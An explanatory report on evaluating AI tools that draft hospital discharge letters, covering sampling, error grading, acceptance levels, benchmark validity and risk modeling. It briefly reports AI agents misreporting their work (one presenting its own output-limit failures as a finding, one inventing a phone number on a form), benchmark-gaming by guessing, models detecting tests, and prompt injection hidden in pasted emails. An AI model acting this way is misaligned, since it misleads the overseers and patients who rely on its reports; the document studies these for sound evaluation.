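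Omissions are harder to define because somebody must first decide what belongs in the letter. NHS England did this for Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarises hospital notes. It describes the work in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a collection published by the MHRA, the UK medicines and devices regulator. Clinicians read invented patient records, decided which facts a good summary should contain and turned them into 49 questions. A language model answered each question twice, once from the notes and once from the summary, and a program compared the answers. If the notes had an answer and the summary did not, the summary scored zero for that question.

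Testers should also mark each fact in an output separately. Changi General Hospital in Singapore has an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up according to a US guideline. In *CGH x Softserve* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), testers compared eight key facts and the final recommendation with specialists' answers for about 100 old reports. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because another finding led to the same advice. Marking only the recommendation would have missed the error. The test took about 30 hours of staff time, and the team warned that 100 reports could not capture the variety of the documents.

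### Choosing the records

A random sample of last year's records shows how the assistant would do on an ordinary day, provided the hospital doesn't remove the awkward cases first. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) used 100 randomly selected hospital stays, all between three and six days long. A hospital that copied this design would not learn how well the assistant summarizes the far longer record of a patient who stayed for five weeks.

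Rare cases need a second sample. Suppose 4% of records contain two conflicting medicine lists. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 40 of them. The hospital might instead test 600 records without a conflict and 400 with one. If the assistant makes 3 dose errors in the first group and 20 in the second, its error rates are 0.5% and 5%. The hospital must then restore the real proportions:

expected error rate = 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 5% = 0.68%

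That is about three wrong drafts a day. Dividing 23 errors by 1,000 records without weighting would give 2.3%, or more than eleven a day. The larger sample of difficult records gives a better estimate of where the assistant fails, but only the weighted figure predicts how often it will fail in use.

NHS England used synthetic notes, which let the team create any case it wanted and share the notes freely. NHS England acknowledges that the test involved no real patient notes and no clinicians working under time pressure. For the discharge assistant, synthetic records could supplement real ones, for example by adding a note about the husband's medicines, but they would include only the kinds of problems the team had thought of.

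### How bad is each error?

A one-word error in an AI summary can matter more than a large omission. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was "moderate", which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The study's ten physicians reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content.

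Sorting errors by type does not capture this difference. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* sets out seven categories in advance, including factual errors, omissions and contradictions. A wrong blood pressure from last Tuesday and a tenfold overdose are both factual errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The hospital needs both because the type helps an engineer find the fault and the severity helps managers decide whether to launch. By the end of its project, NHS England had not settled how to weight severity.

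Doctors should agree on worked examples before grading. They might put a daily dose of methotrexate in the worst grade and a slightly wrong dose of vitamin D in the mildest.

### Setting the pass mark first

If the hospital waits for the results before choosing an acceptance level, it will be tempted to choose one that the assistant has met. Setting the level in advance makes this harder, but the hospital also has to decide what it will do if the assistant fails to meet it.

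NHS England wrote down its expectations before replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its tool. It expected completeness and groundedness (how well the notes support the summary) to improve, and no measure to get significantly worse. Completeness and conciseness improved, groundedness did not change significantly, and readability fell, seemingly because the newer model put more information into each summary. NHS England concluded that people still have to judge what a change in the scores means. That is reasonable, but it means that a significant drop in one measure leads to a discussion rather than automatically ruling out the new model.

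An evaluation of an AI discharge summary tool can start with the letters doctors already write. In Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), the chair of the Royal College of GPs asks for independent evidence that such a tool is at least as safe and effective as the current process, including tests in high-pressure settings. She was concerned about a tool that is now live at two London hospital trusts, according to EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show* (2026).

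Suppose the hospital audits its existing letters and finds a wrong dose of a high-risk drug in one in 5,000 (all figures here are invented). If doctors miss one in ten of the wrong doses in the assistant's drafts, the assistant can make this error in up to one draft in 500 without making the signed letters worse. If doctors miss half, the limit is one draft in 2,500. The hospital therefore cannot set a sensible limit for the model without measuring how well doctors check its drafts.

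| Hazard | Test | Acceptance level |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: wrong dose in the draft | Pharmacists compare drafts with agreed medicine lists | A wrong dose of a high-risk drug in at most 1 draft in 500 |
| H-1: wrong dose in the signed letter | Testers plant wrong doses during ordinary shifts | Doctors catch at least 9 in 10 |
| H-2: missing result or appointment | Two doctors list the essential items before seeing the draft | An urgent item missing from at most 1 draft in 200 |
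| H-3: no letter when the patient needs treatment | Testers time every letter and count failures to produce a draft | 99% signed within a day of discharge |
| H-4: another patient's information | Testers compare names and details with the patient's own record | None in the test; one case stops the launch |

The zero for H-4 is a stopping rule, and meeting it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even demonstrating a rate as low as one in 500 takes many drafts.

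### Testing the doctor and the draft together

Human checking can work well. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that people find omissions especially hard to spot, since they have to notice what isn't there. The hospital should therefore include missing medicines as well as wrong doses among the errors it plants, and report the two catch rates separately.

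Doctors will probably read more closely if they know a test is under way, so the hospital should tell them that it sometimes plants errors in letters as a test, but not when. Before a letter goes out, a second person has to remove any planted error the doctor missed.

NHS England had planned to test for over-reliance but dropped the test because it lacked time and regular users. A related project tracked how much clinicians changed each summary before accepting it. This is easy to measure but hard to interpret, since fewer changes could mean better drafts or more tired readers. Evaluators can distinguish between these explanations by planting errors in the summaries and checking whether clinicians catch them.

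Trials in real use can also show whether doctors want the drafts. A test of the drafts alone could not predict how often doctors would use them. At Stanford, 11 physicians on one unit received AI summaries by email every morning, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that, over 384 discharges, the physicians used some of the AI text in 57% of their final notes.

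### What a test in Groningen found

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation close to the one the hospital needs. It covered 292 discharges from 16 departments of a Dutch academic hospital during one week in April 2025. For each discharge, GPT-4o wrote a summary through a tool built into the hospital's record system, and the researchers paired it with the doctor's own. Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair without knowing which summary the doctor had written. They scored each summary out of five for completeness, correctness and conciseness, and said whether they would trust it in routine use. The researchers had decided in advance how large a difference in scores would matter.

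The doctors' and the model's summaries had the same median total score, 14 out of 15. But both raters trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the model's. Both rejected nine of the model's summaries and none of the doctors'. Twenty of the model's summaries, or 6.8%, scored two points or fewer for completeness, and five of those lacked medication details.

The totals were equal partly because the model lost points for completeness and gained them for conciseness. Its summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the doctors'. A shorter letter doesn't help a patient whose blood thinner is missing from it, so a hospital that cares about H-2 shouldn't add these scores together.

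Mehri and colleagues started with 300 cases and left out six because the tool had failed to produce a summary. That makes sense when comparing writing quality. At the invented hospital, though, the same 2% failure rate would leave doctors with ten letters a day to write from scratch, perhaps late.

The raters found no invented content, but they did not have the full patient records. They could have noticed an absurd dose, but not a plausible one that differed from the record. The study also tested the model's unedited summaries, whereas doctors must review and edit them in routine use. The study is good evidence that the model can write a competent summary, but weak evidence about how many wrong doses would reach a family doctor.

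### Two published procedures

In 2023 Derczynski and colleagues published RiskCards, an early attempt to organise this kind of assessment. Each card describes one risk from a language model's output, with a definition, evidence or a realistic scenario, who could be harmed and how, the conditions needed for harm, and an example prompt with a harmful reply. One card covers a model revealing the confidential instructions that control it. This causes harm only if an outsider extracts the instructions, recognises them as genuine and acts on them.

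Assessors first write down the application, the exact model and its settings. They choose the relevant cards and people with suitable expertise, then try by hand to provoke each risk. They record both failed and successful attempts, and add new findings to the shared collection. Derczynski and colleagues preferred manual work partly because automatic graders go out of date. Some graders treated "toot" as profane, which caused mistakes on Mastodon, a social network where people used the word for a post.

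The example replies came from models available in 2022 and early 2023, so they are now mostly of historical interest. The conditions for harm are still useful, because a hospital that writes "the doctor signs without checking" on a card has identified something else to test. But a card has no field for likelihood or an acceptance level, so two assessors could agree on every entry and still disagree about whether to launch.

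*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, 2025) goes further towards a test plan. Charnetzki and Pomales work at MITRE, which was supporting the US Department of Defense's testing office. Their fictional user is a business analyst who puts questions to a retrieval-augmented system. Like Schulker's military search tool, the system finds documents and answers from them. They built on STPA and on Schulker's study, but found that long lists of hazards overwhelmed the people who had to choose what to test, so they reduced their list to six scenarios. AI specialists rate the technical risk of each scenario, and users rate its effect on their work.

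| Scenario | Technical risk | Effect on the work | Suggested tests include |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user gets malicious content | High | Moderate | Deliberate attacks on the safeguards |
| Someone uses the system without authority | Low | Moderate | Deliberate attacks on the safeguards |
| A harmless request gets unacceptable content | Low | Low | Attempts to provoke that content |
| A poor answer goes undetected | High | High | Trials with users; checks of answers and retrieved documents |
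| The user cannot correct a poor answer | Low | High | Trials with users |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate | Trials with users |

The last two scenarios have only user trials beside them. A developer cannot settle either by running the model on a benchmark.

Charnetzki and Pomales also match tests to the tester's access. Anyone with the finished system can run trials with users or score its answers. Someone with access to its components can check whether the search found the right documents and whether the answer was faithful to them. For example, if the hospital's records link fetched an old medicine list and the model copied it perfectly, the answer would be wrong even though it was faithful to the list, so the engineers should repair the link rather than the model.

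The case study stops before any testing and sets no acceptance levels. Its ratings of "high" and "low" depend on the specialists' judgement. The hospital would still have to fill in most of the right-hand column of its table.

### Who should assess a model that can do anything?

The main objection to this approach is that a general-purpose model has no bounded domain, and its developer cannot foresee everything people will do with it. The same problem exists for self-driving cars. The ISO standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* gives level 5 vehicles, which can operate everywhere, an "unlimited" operational design domain, and a tester cannot work through an unlimited list of conditions.

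Khlaaf agrees that the lack of a defined domain has made the risks of general models intractable to evaluate. She proposes a separate assessment for each intended use. The hospital knows that it wants discharge letters, so OpenAI does not have to anticipate that use.

The answer is sound for the hospital, but it moves much of the work to an organisation with less access to the model. In Groningen, the record system's supplier chose the model and kept its exact instructions secret. Derczynski and colleagues had a related difficulty in 2023, when they could not specify which company was directly responsible for the risk assessment if one released a model, a second trained it further and a third put it in a product.

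The developer, the application's supplier and the hospital can divide the work. The developer can test for abilities and weaknesses that matter to many customers, identify each version of the model and warn customers before changing it. The supplier can test the model together with its instructions and the software around it. The hospital can define its domain, test the application on its own records and find out which errors its doctors catch. If the supplier won't say when the model changes, the hospital cannot know whether its test results still apply.

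Some of this work may not need repeating at every site, just as an airline does not recertify an aircraft design that a regulator has already approved. NHS England similarly hoped to manage the shared safety controls once and use them across many hospital trusts, though each hospital would still need to check its own abbreviations and working habits. Restricting a model to medicine does not by itself give it a narrow domain. NHS England's tool covers any hospital setting, any specialty and all groups of patients, which makes the shared assessment much harder.

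### Beyond the intended use

Even a careful assessment of each intended use can miss deliberate misuse. A random sample of last year's discharge records is unlikely to show what happens when a staff member uses the assistant to look up a neighbour, or when someone hides an instruction to the model in an email that a nurse pastes into the record. Attackers choose their inputs, so the hospital cannot use its ordinary error rate to estimate how often they will succeed and has to test these cases separately.

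Well-meaning people also use systems outside the systems' intended domain. A doctor might paste a child's record into the discharge assistant or ask it which antibiotic to prescribe. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants thought disclaimers were not enough to prevent this and wanted technical barriers. They also worried that strict barriers would make regulated tools less attractive while general chatbots continued to answer the same questions.

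The assistant may drift from its intended role without being asked. The makers of TORTUS, a tool that writes notes from medical consultations, report in the MHRA collection that 2.9% of text chunks in real-world notes showed this drift. An automatic filter reduced the figure to 1.3%. Ordinary software can reject a child's record, but the hospital has no equally simple rule for recognising when a sentence gives advice instead of summarising.

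Unfamiliar conditions can also be hard to detect. NHS England added a new disease to its synthetic notes to test whether its scores would reveal the change, and they did not. The team thought the model had inferred the meaning from the symptoms and other context, so the summaries may have been good. But the disease was also new to the model that graded the summaries, so it could have missed the same mistakes. The completeness score fell only after the team removed the surrounding information.

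Agents, which use software tools to carry out several steps, make the domain harder to describe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends specifying an explicit contract and failure modes for each tool, and designing agents to ask for clarification or abstain when they would otherwise make a confident mistake. This helps with individual tools but does not cover what they do together. If the hospital gave its assistant five tools, the assistant could use them in 780 different sequences of one to four steps, and the cases would also vary with the contents of the records.

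Suppose the assistant drafts a letter with the patient's new dose, orders tablets from yesterday's medicine list, and messages the patient to follow the label. The letter is correct, the pharmacy supplies what the assistant ordered, and the message arrives, but the patient takes the wrong dose because the label gives the old one. If the assistant orders the tablets before the doctor signs the letter, even a doctor who reads the whole letter may be too late to stop the order.

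## Do benchmark scores predict what happens in use?

The hospital will need weeks of work to test the assistant on its own records, with its own doctors checking the drafts. The supplier can more quickly provide the underlying model's scores on public benchmarks. These scores can help the hospital choose between models, but they are a much poorer guide to what happens when people rely on a model. Several trials have now measured the difference between benchmark performance and results in use.

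### Two ways a good score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Suppose the supplier reports the "accuracy" of its letters by counting how many words each draft shares with a letter a doctor wrote. This measures similarity of wording rather than accuracy, so a draft with "daily" where the doctor wrote "weekly" could match 199 of 200 words and score 99.5%.

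External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other people, places and times. Suppose pharmacists check every dose in 1,000 drafts and find two errors. They have measured the right thing, but if all the records came from a hospital with electronic prescribing, the result may not hold at one where doctors type medicines as free text.

Testers fix the first problem by changing how they mark, and the second by changing which records they test. If a supplier responds to a doubtful score by adding another 10,000 records of the same kind, both problems remain.

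### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how researchers design benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, screened out the less relevant papers, and 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of the 445 | Why it matters |
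|---|---|---|
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78.2% | Without a definition, nobody can judge whether the tasks fit |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | Otherwise readers have to take the link on trust |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% | A fragment of a job may be easier than the job |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% | Convenient tasks may not represent the rest |
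| Scored at least partly by exact match | 81.3% | This suits a single dose better than a whole letter |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% | This is a direct check on external validity |
| Reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test | 16.0% | A small lead may be luck |

Even the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

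The choice of tasks can subtly distort a score. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning", partly because the problems also test reading comprehension. Because a benchmark can support one claim and not another, a hospital told that a benchmark is "validated" should ask which claim it was validated for.

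The percentages in the table are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which a supplier may well quote. It examined how people build benchmarks but did not test whether the better-built ones predict results in use, which would require measuring those results.

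### Three trials with people

Andrew Bean, who led the review, also led a randomised trial at Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

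When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some participants left out details the model needed, and some did not act on correct suggestions.

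The models' score of 94.9% fairly measured what they knew about these scenarios, but it did not predict how they would perform in conversations with the public. The researchers also tried exam-style medical questions and simulated patients, and neither predicted the failures they saw with real people. The gap between test scores and results in use might be smaller at the hospital, because newer models may ask better questions and the users are doctors, who know which details matter. But testing the model alone cannot show how large that gap is.

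METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied a different group of users in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers brought 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed they had saved 20%. If the hospital wants to know whether the assistant saves time, it should time tasks as well as survey users.

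*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second METR experiment, with newer tools, that did not reproduce the result. For ten programmers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Trials that randomly withhold a tool are less reliable when participants refuse to work without it.

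*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) addresses a worry about misuse by testing whether language models, which had done well on written biology tests, would help beginners in the laboratory. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with only the internet, on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic code. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

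Those percentages represent four and five people, too few to show much. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The researchers estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that models of that time did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they doubled a beginner's chances on a typical task.

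All three trials measured how much people's results changed when they had a model's help, whereas most benchmarks measure what the model does alone. A high benchmark score doesn't show how much a person could already do, what they would tell the model, or whether they could carry out its advice.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Models can also disappoint when they work alone, so people are not the whole explanation. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 it compared this index with models' performance on tasks closer to a job (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, in areas such as graphic design, data-centre research and experiment planning. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get.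 It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece, so the score does not mean that either model could do 65% of an employee's job. In one experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

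In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Astra again averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stopped at their first attempts. They also favoured their own output over better work by people, so having a model mark its own letters is risky.

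Suppose the November test had 11 tasks, like October's, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure). The standard error of the 17-point average gap would then be 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points. Fable 5.2 would probably be the better model for Epoch's work, but its true lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

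An overall index can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. An average of the two subjects would be of little use to most buyers, including hospitals.

The November result that no model met the standard on any task also needs a caveat. In the October round, Hong and colleagues had removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers drop the tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready.

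A high benchmark score also doesn't mean that a model can match professionals on most freelance work. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare a model's work on freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered. Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The same model scored about 75% on a collection of benchmarks run by the company Vals AI. The two percentages measure different things, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but a manager who saw only the 75% could easily expect too much. The 15.8% figure may also become outdated, since the best agent managed only 2.5% when the index began.

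### Why scores can be too high or too low

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* why benchmarks can overstate what a model can do. To mark a task automatically, its designer has to specify exactly what counts as success, and developers can then train a model towards that specification. They can do this without cheating, because the exercises they use in training increasingly resemble benchmarks. Test questions, or close paraphrases of them, also leak into training data.

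Training a model to score well on a benchmark can make it worse in use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every multiple-choice medical question, guessing when it is unsure. If it is unsure about one question in five and picks among four options at random, it scores five percentage points higher than a model that answers "I don't know" to those questions. In a hospital, the guessing model would fill in an unclear dose when it should leave it blank for the doctor to check.

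One check for leaks is to repeat the test with material newer than the training data. Epoch did something like this with *Slay the Spire*, a video game that is almost a decade old and that models know a lot about. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the hardest setting. Mantell and Stewart report that it won 35% on the sequel, released in 2026. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the model's skill clearly did not come only from reading about the old game. The hospital could do the same by testing the assistant on records written last month.

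Scores can also be too low. A model may be able to do a task but fail because of a login puzzle meant to keep out bots, a limit on how many requests it can send, or an unusual answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks required structured formats, which can themselves be difficult for models.

Refusals can have an even larger effect. Anthropic built Fable 5 to refuse some questions in sensitive subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93.18% when Vals AI passed the refused questions to another model, Opus 4.8. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. If Fable 5 was right on about 93% of the questions it answered, it must have refused about 40% of the full set.

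A hospital choosing between the two figures should count a refusal as a failure, because the doctor gets no draft. To assess misuse risk, an assessor needs to know what Fable 5 could do without its refusals. Neither figure measures that, because part of the 93.18% comes from Opus 4.8.

There is no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out, because their sizes differ between models and between subjects. On the overall Vals index, counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score by only 0.22 points. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which adds another error of unknown size.

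Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of AI systems "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level questions but struggle with some simpler things, such as recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. This makes it unsafe to infer easy skills from hard ones, as people are used to doing with each other. A doctor who has passed a difficult pharmacology exam can surely copy a dose from one page to another, but an AI system with a high score on a medical exam may not be able to, so a hospital still has good reason to test it on copying doses.

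### Putting one app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues propose supplementing benchmarks with "open-world evaluations," in which an AI agent tackles a long, messy task in real conditions. Evaluators run only one or a few such tasks. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are studying, and they read the record of what it did instead of relying on a single score.

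In the first test, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Many coding benchmarks would have ended once the program worked, but this agent also had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded, though a person had to intervene once, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The test cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

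The agent also made up a telephone number for the review form. An automatic test that checked only whether the app reached the store would have recorded a success. The evaluators found the invented number by reading the logs. A hospital would want to know if its assistant also made up missing telephone numbers.

The main weakness of this approach is its small sample size. An agent that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will sometimes succeed on the attempt the evaluators watch. For a misuse assessment, one success may be enough to cause concern, because someone who can try 20 times with that agent has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (assuming the attempts are independent). But a hospital gets one draft for each patient and needs it to be right, so a single success is very weak evidence that the agent is reliable enough to use there.

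Repeating the test is difficult. Apple may change its forms, and next year's agent may find a description of this year's test on the internet. Another team may also intervene more often, which makes it hard to separate the agent's achievement from the team's. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators record every intervention, publish the logs, report costs, and report success rates when they can afford repeated attempts. They accept that open-world evaluations cannot cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. Reading the full logs is also impractical when a long task produces hundreds of millions of tokens.

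The hospital could apply the idea on a small scale by following 20 letters from the ward to the family doctor. This might reveal an out-of-date medicine list or a letter stuck in a queue, problems that a test of drafts would miss. Twenty letters would be too few to show whether dose errors occur in one draft in 100 or one in 1,000.

### What benchmarks do well

Despite these limits, a hospital manager should still consider benchmarks. A benchmark often costs a small fraction of what one open-world test does, and other people can repeat it and dispute the result. Kapoor and colleagues want open-world tests to supplement benchmarks. They cite the statistician David Donoho, who described this kind of shared target as the "secret sauce" behind the success of machine learning.

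Benchmarks also often rank models correctly when the differences in score are large. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by more than seven points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and completed about twice as many freelance projects to a professional standard. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were near the top of Epoch's index in October and also led its test of real work. The ranking is less reliable for models with similar scores, as the November test showed. Too few comparisons have been published to say exactly how large a difference in scores must be to predict a difference on the wards.

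Repeatability is probably the test's most useful feature for the hospital. If the hospital reruns its 1,000 test records whenever the supplier changes the model, a jump from two dose errors to 20 is a clear reason to stop and investigate, even if neither number exactly matches the error rate on the wards. The hospital should keep these records away from the supplier, because a later model may otherwise be trained on them.

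### Using a score in a risk assessment

Ziosi and colleagues separate risk analysis (estimating likelihood and consequences) from risk evaluation (deciding whether the risk is acceptable). A benchmark score can supply evidence for the analysis, but it cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable because it doesn't measure how much harm the hospital and its patients are willing to tolerate.

| What the hospital or another assessor wants to do | Is a benchmark score enough? |
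|---|---|
| Draw up a shortlist of models | Usually, if the gaps are large and the tasks resemble the job |
| Notice that a new version has got worse | Yes for the abilities tested, if the tasks and settings stay the same |
| Show that a model has an ability | Yes, if the test measures that ability and the answers have not leaked |
| Show that a model lacks an ability | Only if testers tried hard to get its best performance and removed incidental obstacles |
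| Predict the share of drafts with a wrong dose | No. This takes a representative sample of the hospital's own records |
| Predict how many wrong letters reach patients | No. This also takes a test of how well doctors check the drafts |

OpenAI's team based its "improbable" rating of the weapons hazard for Codex on the fourth row. The last two rows require the most work from the hospital because no public benchmark includes its abbreviations or its doctors. Estimating the probability of harm from even a sound score requires further assumptions about people and circumstances.

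Suppose the supplier offers two models that score 91% and 89% on a benchmark of medical summaries. If the benchmark has 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital would learn more by running both models on a few hundred of its own records and having pharmacists count the wrong doses in the summaries.

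## How can a benchmark score become an estimate of risk?

An analyst can turn a benchmark score into an estimate of risk by adding what the test doesn't measure, such as how often people will use the ability and how much damage they will do with it. Researchers have developed this method furthest for cyberattacks, because they can count past attacks and use several benchmarks of the skills involved. A hospital could use the same method, with better data, to estimate the risk of using AI for its discharge letters.

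### What a capability test leaves out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, divide risk assessment into identifying a hazard, analysing its frequency and analysing its consequences. Someone who builds a cybersecurity benchmark identifies a hazard by choosing which ability to test. The score also gives a little information about frequency, since criminals are more likely to use a model that does the job reliably. Frequency also depends on whether they adopt the model at all, which they probably will if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many people at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether they could already do the same thing without it.

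Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into handing over passwords or money. Several studies had found that language models write these emails well, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If losing free web addresses reduced phishing that much, the difficulty of writing the emails was probably not what had limited it.

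The tests may also have measured the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by Cormac Herley that scammers deliberately write implausible messages so that only the most gullible people reply. A model's ability to write flawless English would not help scammers do that.

These figures are old, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. But their general point doesn't depend on what has happened to phishing since. A model's score can double while the harm stays the same if the model doesn't affect what limits the harm.

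### An equation for a year of attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has developed a method that includes the missing parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from one kind of attack as:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

They then split the chance of success into steps and multiply the chances together, as in an event tree. This method resembles the three-factor formula in PRA for AI but is more detailed.

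A companion study works through an example. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, consider professional criminal groups that break into small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. Without AI, they estimate:

| Factor | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% |
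| Damage per success | $0.8 million |

The groups make 2,000 attempts a year, of which 128 succeed, and the damage comes to about $102 million. The 6.4% success rate is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, none of which is very unlikely on its own. The first has a 60% chance of success, the second 50% and the last 80%. Most of the damage comes from getting the company running again, which costs $650,000 per successful attack. The ransom adds only $165,000, because the study assumes that 30% of victims pay, with an average payment of $550,000.

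An analyst can check such figures against other evidence. They imply that each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per person before costs, which is plausible for skilled criminals. If all such criminals earned about the same, total ransom payments would be around $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in 2024. The agreement is reassuring about the ransom figures but provides little evidence about the much larger recovery costs.

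### SaferAI's six steps

The analysts first choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, combining the types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities, far too many to study, so the analysts keep those that are realistic, have often happened before and seem likely to become worse with AI. The companion study ended up with nine scenarios.

Next, the analysts break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate. Smaller parts are easier to match with a benchmark, but splitting can go too far. For example, an expert may know roughly how often attackers get into a company without knowing how they do it. If the analysts replace that estimate with separate estimates for particular routes, they will leave some routes out.

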